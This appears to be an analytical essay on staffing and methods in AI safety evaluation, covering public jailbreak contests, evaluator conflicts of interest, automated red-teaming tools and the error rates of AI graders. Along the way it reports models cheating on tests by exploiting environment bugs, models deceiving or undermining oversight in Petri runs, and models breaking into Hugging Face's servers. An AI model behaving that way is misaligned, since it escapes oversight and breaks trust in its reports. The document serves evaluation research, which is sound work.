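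The study recommends that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the testing. This would make the exercises slower and harder to coordinate, but it would give more institutes practice at running a test and finding out why it failed, which they can't get from translating and labelling.

### The public

At the DEF CON 31 hacking conference in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. In 50-minute sessions, they chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or state something false. They succeeded in about 15% of the 17,469 conversations, and the winners received graphics cards.

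The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan held a much larger contest in spring 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models acting as agents in settings such as shopping and finance. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, or roughly 3%. The prizes came to about $170,000, or less than $3 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the contest.

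| Exercise | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEF CON 31 (2023) | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | about 15% of conversations |
| UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan (2025) | nearly 2,000 | about 1.8 million attacks | more than 60,000 attacks |
| Anthropic's public challenge (2025) | 339 | more than 300,000 chats | four people passed every level |

The success rates aren't comparable, because the tasks differed and one conversation at DEF CON could contain many attempts. The totals for the first two exercises also don't show whether a few gifted people produced most of the successes.

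In February 2025, Anthropic ran a challenge in which participants had to get past new safeguards and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants (1.2%) succeeded, and only one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. Skill at attacking AI systems may therefore be as concentrated as RAND thought the scarcest security skills were.

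If one person in 100 can get past a safeguard, a group of 30 typical participants has only about a 26% chance of including such a person, while a crowd of 339 has a 97% chance. This is the best argument for inviting the public, since nobody knows in advance who can do it. A contest also serves as a large work test, which most participants take without pay, and the organisers can offer jobs to those who succeed.

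A bug bounty is a company's open offer to pay anyone who reports a real flaw, usually with more money for more serious flaws. Unlike a contest, which runs for a fixed time and ranks participants, a bounty can stay open for years and pays only people who find something. Companies like bounties for this reason, but a bounty that produces no reports is hard to interpret, because people may have searched carefully and found nothing, or may have decided the reward wasn't worth their time.

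Before its public challenge, Anthropic ran a bounty with rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an earlier version of the safeguards. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that nobody can succeed, because it is statistically consistent with up to 1.6% of such people being able to do it. The later challenge had four winners, but they don't prove that the first group overlooked anything, because the version they tested refused fewer harmless requests.

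*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that outsiders bring a wider range of people and experience, have no conflicts of interest, and can respond quickly to new problems. The claim about conflicts is too strong for outsiders who hope to win a prize or a job from the company. The claim about range is more convincing, because a Yoruba speaker or a benefits adviser may notice a failure that a security engineer in San Francisco would not think of.

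The public can't do most of an evaluator's work, however. A company can't give thousands of strangers a model without safeguards, or let them read its incident log. In dangerous subjects, the organisers may have to keep a successful attack secret. Somebody also has to judge the results, and 1.8 million attacks are far more than 150 evaluators could read. Contests are suited to testing the safeguards on products that people can already use, where one clearly successful attack is enough to prove a flaw.

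### Staff from AI companies

METR recruited from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026. Someone who has worked on a large training run knows which records exist, which shortcuts people take under pressure and which answers to an evaluator's questions are evasive. This knowledge would be slow to teach because much of it concerns unpublished systems.

Recruiting such people also creates conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces careers and funding among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluation. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluation organisation. Page Hedley, who runs the standards organisation Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later directed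 the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder. Bak-Coleman argues that many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have prioritised risks from advanced AI.

METR has disclosed such ties, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges, who quotes the disclosure, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under the standards for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

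The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, is supposed to manage such conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In a hypothetical example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. During the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary. AEF-1 also can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose access next time if their report is harsh, and it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

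These are real gaps, and a rule on pending job offers would be easy to add. But while ties like these give evaluators reasons to be lenient, they don't show that evaluators have been lenient. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in May, which one would not expect from an evaluator that Anthropic controlled.

A subtler problem is that people from the same network may overlook the same things even if they are completely honest. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. The chance that both miss it is:

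chance both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each evaluator's chance of missing the flaw, and r is the correlation between their mistakes. If p is 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the flaw 4% of the time. This rises to 12% with a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second evaluator adds nothing.

Shared views also affect what evaluators test. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture", in which evaluation comes to serve frontier companies' purposes because it happens on their terms. A group of former AI researchers who worry about losing control of AI will naturally test for that, and may never check whether a model treats disabled job applicants fairly. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", would presumably choose very different tests. Hiring a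 few people who share Bak-Coleman's views might reveal more blind spots than hiring another engineer from Anthropic.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a blanket ban on evaluators with past ties to a frontier developer both impractical and undesirable. It discusses rotating evaluators to keep them from growing too close to the company, but each newcomer then has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Where rotation isn't possible, the evaluators' colleagues outside the company could review the findings.

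A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. Former Anthropic employees would have to wait a year or two before evaluating Anthropic, but could evaluate OpenAI or Google immediately, since much of what they know about training and testing models applies there too. They could still explain to colleagues how such companies work. The rule wouldn't address friendships across companies or hopes of a future job, which would require disclosure and some outsiders on the team.

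### METR's team inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

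METR will publish its own assessments. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto these assessments but can require METR to remove certain categories of information, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is better than an ordinary non-disclosure agreement because readers can learn when the two sides disagree.

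Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes METR's position look stronger than it is, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its examiners. METR's team is more like journalists with very good access. It can embarrass the company, which may be enough to change some decisions, but it can't order anyone to delay a model.

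Embedding also ties up scarce staff. If all six are technical staff, METR has committed almost a quarter of the 25 technical staff listed on its website to one company. Teams of the same size at four companies would take 24 of them, leaving one for all other work. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's models had broken into that summer. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

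### Consultancies and the Accenture agreement

A large consultancy can provide far more people than METR. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, testing and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years.

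That is $200 million a year from each company. If they spent all of it on evaluators who cost as much as METR's top salary, it would pay for about 800 people, more than five times the technical staff of METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute combined. Much of the money will presumably go on computing and tools, and neither company has said how many evaluators it will pay for. Accenture can probably find plenty of project managers and software engineers among its existing staff. But it may have to compete with everyone else for the small group of people who can elicit hidden abilities, and it could well outbid a non-profit or a government institute.

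The main objection is that Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore earns money from Anthropic for evaluating Claude and from other companies for helping them use it. A report that Claude was unsafe could hurt both lines of business.

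On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories that would rule out this arrangement. It states that organisations with embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, and staff of several organisations that might compete with Accenture for this work, though their interest in the outcome doesn't make the condition unreasonable. Since 2002, US law has restricted the consulting that accounting firms can sell to companies they audit. The restriction followed the collapse of Enron, which had also paid its auditor large consulting fees.

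Anthropic replies that it would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet. It also says that embedded evaluators don't reduce its own responsibility for the safety of its models. The first point is a fair defence of Anthropic paying for the work, because waiting for a better system would have meant fewer outside evaluators inside the company.

Pooled funding is a weaker defence of choosing Accenture. AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluators. Accenture could then criticise Claude without worrying that Anthropic would end the evaluation contract. But the firm would still have thousands of consultants whose work depends on clients trusting Claude.

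Anthropic might have struggled to find a large consultancy without such ties. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Claude available to its 470,000 staff, and other large firms also have partnerships with AI companies. Smaller firms have fewer conflicts but can't provide hundreds of people. Under the criteria Anthropic published in October, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. For Accenture, $200 million a year is a tiny share of its annual revenue of about $70 billion, but the Anthropic contract could be very important to Faculty's managers.

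Investors seem to have welcomed the deal, as Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading (Reuters, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation*, 2026). Under the classification in *FLARE-AI*, the work is second-party evaluation because the developer hires the evaluator. Only evaluators without such a contract count as third parties. Accenture's tests could still be very good, since contractors often find serious flaws in their clients' systems and the clients are usually glad to know about them. The conflict of interest matters more when Accenture has to tell the public something that Anthropic would rather keep quiet.

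A practical way to guard against lenient reports would be to have METR and Accenture test some of the same things. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. If both teams examined the same safeguard and only METR found a serious flaw, Accenture would have to explain why it hadn't. If Accenture alone tests the safeguards while METR studies the risk of losing control, nobody will be able to notice a lenient report.

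## Automated red-teaming and AI graders

AI models can do much of the work of testing other AI models. They can write scenarios, play the user or the attacker, and grade the transcripts. An evaluation organisation can double its automated testing by paying for more computing power, without hiring anyone. Anthropic has used an automated tool called Petri to help assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025.

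Automation relieves the shortage of evaluators only if it takes over work they would otherwise do. Models are already good at running tests in bulk but much less reliable at designing tests or judging research.

### How an automated evaluation runs

Suppose evaluators want to know how often a chatbot praises users' bad ideas. They start by describing the behaviour precisely enough for a stranger to recognise it. They might count praise for a business plan that would obviously bankrupt the user, but not a polite reluctance to criticise someone's poem.

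An AI model turns this description into scenarios. In one, a user wants to spend her savings on a café in a village with no visitors. In another, a user plans to leave his job to sell a product that nobody has bought. A model then plays each user and talks to the chatbot for several turns, adapting to its replies. If a scenario involves tools, such as an email account, the model makes up their output, so nobody receives a real email.

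Another model, the AI grader, reads each transcript and scores how strongly the behaviour appears. The evaluators read a sample of the transcripts, including some with low scores. If the grader has misunderstood what they meant, they rewrite the description and run the test again.

The description often takes the most thought. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallowed. A grader can apply that definition only if each task makes clear what it disallows. METR also believes the prompts in a test can affect how often a model cheats, so two teams using the same definition but different prompts could get different cheating rates for the same model.

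Petri came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in October 2025. The user writes a short instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to find out whether a model would deceive its employer. An "auditor" model acts out the scenario with simulated users and tools, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. The first trial tested 14 frontier models on 111 instructions and produced examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. At an hour each, the 1,554 combinations would have taken one person most of a working year. Anthropic says users can test an idea with only minutes of hands-on effort.

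People still had to interpret some of the results. Models sometimes tried to report a fictional employer even for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. Counting these attempts wouldn't show whether a model had high standards or had merely recognised a familiar plot.

Anthropic followed Petri with Bloom, a tool for measuring one behaviour at a time (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios to measure how often and how severely it appears, whereas a Petri user supplies a scenario and looks at many kinds of behaviour in it. *Bloom* reports results for four behaviours across 16 models.

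Anthropic built these tools partly because hand-written tests take a long time to develop and soon go out of date. The questions may leak into the training data of new models, or the models may become too capable for the tests to reveal much. Bloom can generate new scenarios for the same behaviour each time it runs. But if two laboratories test two models on different scenarios, part of the difference in their results may come from the scenarios. To reproduce a result, a laboratory needs the same settings and examples as the original testers.

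Generated scenarios can also look artificial, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic to reduce this problem. Petri has since become a joint project of Meridian Labs, which develops evaluation software, and the UK AI Security Institute's red team, so outside evaluators no longer rely on an AI developer to maintain it. However, they still have to assume that any developer can download Petri and train models to do well on it.

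### How closely graders agree with people

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's grading by scoring 40 transcripts themselves and comparing their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A rank correlation of 1 means the model ranked the transcripts in the same order as the people did. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92.

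They also gave Bloom ten models that researchers had made to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model. For the tenth, the researchers looked more closely and found that the ordinary model showed the odd behaviour about as often. In a separate check on whether models favour themselves when judging other models, Bloom ranked the models in the same order as an earlier test that Anthropic had designed by hand.

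This is good evidence that Bloom can rank transcripts and models. It is weaker evidence about how common a behaviour is, because a grader can get the order right and still give scores that are too high. Suppose people would score three transcripts 5, 5 and 6 out of 10, and the grader scores them 7, 7 and 8. The order is the same, but Bloom counts a behaviour as present at 7 or above, so it would report the behaviour in all three transcripts even though none of the human scores reach that threshold. Opus 4.1 agreed with people particularly well on very high and very low scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

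Two AI graders can also disagree widely. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to work out whether visitors to a hacking practice site had attacked by hand or with software. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881, so they disagreed about at least 301. Both were leading models at the time, and this was a simpler question than whether a chatbot had tried to deceive someone.

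### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

To turn a grader's flags into an estimate of how common a behaviour is, evaluators need to know two things about the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of transcripts containing the behaviour that it flags. Its specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it correctly leaves alone. The flags come from both groups:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

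Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6% of transcripts, the true rate is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.2%. Reporting the rate as 6% would overstate it fivefold.

In a batch of 10,000 transcripts, about 118 would contain the behaviour, and the grader would catch 106 of them. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 9,882, or 494 transcripts. Roughly four in five of its 600 flags would therefore be false. The grader is right about 95% of transcripts without the behaviour, but these are so much more common that its errors on them outnumber its correct flags.

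The table shows how strongly the estimate depends on specificity. In every row, the grader has 90% sensitivity and flags 6% of transcripts.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 94% | 0% | 100% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 82% |
| 96% | 2.3% | 65% |
| 97% | 3.4% | 48% |
| 99% | 5.6% | 16% |

Sensitivity matters much less when the behaviour is rare. At 95% specificity, reducing sensitivity from 90% to 70% raises the estimated true rate only from 1.2% to 1.5%.

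Evaluators therefore need a precise figure for specificity, and small samples don't provide one. Suppose people read 200 transcripts that don't contain the behaviour and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten. The estimated specificity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%, so the true rate of the behaviour in the example could be anywhere from zero to nearly 4%.

The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new transcripts as on those that people checked. This can fail when a new model writes in a different style, or in a language that the grader handles badly. If the grader in the example flagged only 3% of a new batch, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that the specificity must be higher on these transcripts than people had measured.

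The same errors can distort comparisons between models. If the grader flags 6% of one model's transcripts and 7% of another's, the two models look almost equally safe, but the corrected rates are 1.2% and 2.4%, so the second model misbehaves twice as often. However, if the second model gets more flags only because its more dramatic writing style sets off more false alarms, the two models may misbehave equally often.

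Large searches need extremely high specificity. In Anthropic's search of 9.2 million transcripts, a grader with a specificity of 99.9% would have raised about 9,200 false alarms, and somebody would have had to sort them from the real cases.

Evaluators can reduce false alarms by counting only the transcripts that two graders flag independently. If both graders in the example had the same accuracy and their mistakes were unrelated, they would both wrongly flag only 0.25% of innocent transcripts, and the false share of the flags would fall from about 82% to 21%, but they would catch 81% of the real cases rather than 90%. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, about 72% of the joint flags would still be false. Graders trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes, and the model they are grading may make them too.

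### Human and automated attackers

Red-teaming is easier to automate when it is clear whether an attack has worked. For example, most challenges on Crucible, the site that Mulla and colleagues studied, involve getting a language model to reveal hidden text, which the attacker then submits as proof. Their data cover 30 challenges, 1,674 users and 214,271 attempts over the 400 days to March 2025.

Attackers who used any automation eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Each case in this table is one user's work on one challenge, and the number of manual cases is the total minus the automated ones.

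| How the user attacked | Cases | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| With automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| By hand and with automation | 187 | 63.1% |

The automated attackers' higher success rate does not seem to come from choosing easier challenges. If people working by hand had tried the same mix of challenges, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly their actual rate. Leaving out the two challenges that nobody solved by hand narrows the gap, but the automated attackers still lead by about 71% to 54%.

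The two groups probably contained different people, though. Someone who writes a program to attack a model is likely to be more skilled and determined than a casual visitor. Half the users made 18 or fewer attempts in total, and 41% never solved anything. The researchers also initially labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who typed three messages and left counted as a failure of manual red-teaming. A fair comparison would give equally skilled people the same number of hours and randomly assign half of them to use automated tools.

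When people succeeded by hand, they were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 minutes for automated attackers. Mulla and colleagues describe this as a 5.2-fold difference, but 11.6 is nearly eight times 1.5. They also warn that the comparison is biased, because people don't write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

Automation did best on problems that required systematic search. In one automated session, the attack succeeded on the 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. People sometimes did better when a challenge depended on context or an unusual idea, and in one such session a person succeeded on the 12th attempt.

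The times don't fit this pattern neatly. On challenges where the model was connected to other systems, automated attackers were faster by a median of 12 minutes. But on the search problems that should have suited software, manual attackers were faster by 13 minutes. Automation may have raised the chance of success on those problems while wasting time on attempts a person would have skipped. Some challenges had only one or two automated successes, so the differences between types of challenge are uncertain.

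Experienced human red-teamers far outperformed automated attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). They succeeded more than 70% of the time against models whose defences had stopped all but a few per cent of automated attacks. Part of their advantage came from having more chances, because they could hold a conversation over several turns while each automated attack was a single message.

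An attacker's effort may matter more than whether the attacker is a person or a program. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human attackers, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. An automated test that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety if its attacks weren't designed for the system being tested.

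These comparisons all predate the agents of 2026, which can plan an attack and revise it without a person writing the program, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Automated attackers have clearly improved since Crucible's users were writing scripts, so a new comparison would probably favour automation more. But human attackers can now use the same agents, so it would be more useful to compare people with and without agents than to compare people with software.

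Crucible is also unusual in having a clear test of success. If an automated attacker gets a model to produce ten pages on making a pathogen, there is no hidden text to check the instructions against to confirm that they would work. An AI grader may mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one. Evaluators can automate thousands of such attacks, but the results are only as reliable as the judgement of the person or AI grading the answers.

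### Designing tests and judging research

Even if evaluators can run a thousand tests overnight, they still have to decide which tests are worth running. In the assessment that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, METR examined whether models could help with this by asking them to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

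The same assessment rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, even though none of the evaluations was good enough for METR to use in its research (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The bar is presumably lower than what METR needs for its research. A proposal can be promising and still need so much rewriting that a researcher would rather start again. Many proposals from new human staff would probably also not be good enough to use, so a human comparison would make the result easier to interpret.

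Models have improved quickly at this task. A year earlier, METR rated them "clearly below the bar". But few tasks in METR's new set depend on judgement, so it is hard to predict when a model will design an evaluation that METR wants to use. Progress is much easier to measure on tasks with checkable answers. Recent models can finish tasks of this kind that take a person about a week, and the length of task they can manage has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

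Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to everyday work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate how long a real task could be before models failed more than 20% of the time. Faisal reports that Naam's estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while METR's chart would have suggested about 11 hours and five hours. An evaluation team's work includes tasks that resemble METR's coding tasks, such as building a test environment, and tasks that don't, such as deciding whether a company's safety argument holds.

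Models may find it easier to design a study than to choose what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the political scientist had, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. If this also holds for AI evaluation, a person could choose the threat and let a model plan the test. The result may not carry over from political science, however, and Hall and Myers also point to analyses according to which AI has better taste in experiments than human experts and its ability to direct its own research is doubling every three months.

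The evidence from AI safety research is less encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

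With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best result from August is therefore at the edge of what guessing would usually produce, and a score a little below 50% doesn't mean that the model is worse than chance. The results do suggest that general progress in AI hasn't made models much better at this task. METR similarly found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

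Yet AI agents have already beaten experts at some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison doesn't show how the researchers would have done with months to refine their ideas. The agents' methods may also work less well on frontier models.

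These results are compatible because the tasks give different feedback. An agent that wants to reduce sycophancy can try a method, measure the result and try again, so it doesn't need good judgment about which methods to try if it can make enough attempts. A model that has to choose between two research proposals gets one guess, and even experts may not find out for years whether it was right.

Elicitation, probably the scarcest skill in AI evaluation, looks more like the task that the agents did well. An agent could try hundreds of changes and keep those that raised the score, which might ease the shortage where it is worst. But the agent might also raise the score by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so someone would have to check that the model had really shown more ability.

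How much automation could reduce the number of evaluators needed depends on how they spend their time. In the central case, mandatory audits required 60 evaluators. If half of their time goes on running tests and reading transcripts, and automation cuts that half by 90%, the audits would need 33. If automation eliminated that half entirely, they would still need 30 evaluators for the remaining work, which is the work that models do worst.

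## What human experts still have to do

The estimate that automation could cut the number of evaluators needed from 60 to 33 depends on people spending little time checking the AI's work. If checking takes longer, automation saves much less.

### How far automation stretches a fixed number of experts

Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of the experts' work. People still have to check the results, which takes a fraction *v* of the time they would have needed to do the same work by hand. The experts' capacity then grows by this factor:

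multiplier = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a × v)

If AI does 80% of the work and people can check that work in 10% of the time it would take to do it themselves, the same people can do 1 ÷ (0.20 + 0.08), or about 3.6 times as much. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, they can do only about 1.7 times as much.

| Share of work automated | No checking | Checking takes 10% as long | Checking takes 27% as long | Checking takes 50% as long |
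| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 20.0 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

When checking is slow, automating more of the work adds little capacity. In the last column, raising the automated share from 80% to 95% increases the multiplier only from 1.7 to 1.9, and full automation would only double capacity.

The 27% figure comes from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts, but the experts preferred its work to a human expert's only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average task takes about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working without the model.

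That calculation is harsh, since many of the attempts that lost were still usable, and newer models fail less often. But a better model only reduces the work experts have to redo, and they still have to review its output. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's analysis of time savings from AI, review time alone would limit GPT-5's speed-up to a factor of 3.6, even if it never made a mistake.

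Checking costs much less when people can read a sample instead of everything. Pinterest uses a language model to label posts that may break its rules, and tests the labels against those of its own specialists. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review, with decisions of similar quality. Reading transcripts for signs of cheating is much like Pinterest's task. Reviewing a company's safety argument is more like the tasks in *GDPval*, because an expert has to read the whole argument to judge it.

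### Graders that share the model's mistakes

A second AI model can save experts time by checking the first, but this works well only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so a fair measure has to subtract that:

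similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. The measure Goel and colleagues used also accounts for which wrong answers the models gave and how confident they were.

Nine AI graders marked other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation isn't bias, because good graders resemble good models, which deserve higher marks. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. One Qwen grader marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

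Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and that their results don't prove similarity causes the higher marks.

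The problem persists in current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

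effective graders = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of graders and r is the average correlation, so the three graders provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders (3 ÷ 2.12). On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, individual graders were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

Adding more models doesn't reliably help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote the models that were right.

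AI graders also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it. All eight models showed this bias, including those whose answers ranked among the worst. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly.

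AI graders' apparent preference for their own answers may mostly reflect uncertainty on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) took questions that the grader itself had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. The grader often preferred that answer too. Uncertainty on hard questions explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, although some real bias remained. Most of the models in that study are now old, and Ansari and colleagues used a different design, which compares several graders' assessments of a single answer.

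The cause makes little difference to an AI evaluator, because a grader that shares a model's misunderstanding will pass the model's mistake whether or not it recognises the writing. Detailed marking criteria help somewhat when they are easy to verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small model still overrated itself by nearly 11 points on a medical test with such criteria. Using a grader from a different company is an easy precaution, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest it won't remove most of the shared errors.

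### Checking the grader against people

Evaluators therefore need a check set, a collection of transcripts that both people and the grader have judged. The people should be able to recognise the behaviour and shouldn't see the grader's verdict first. The transcripts should resemble those in the real test, in the same languages and preferably from the same model. The set also has to include enough transcripts with the behaviour and enough without it, because evaluators need the grader's error rate on each kind to correct its results. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts AI ratings in place of human ones in some low-stakes work, but treats experts' ratings as the standard for assessing safety.

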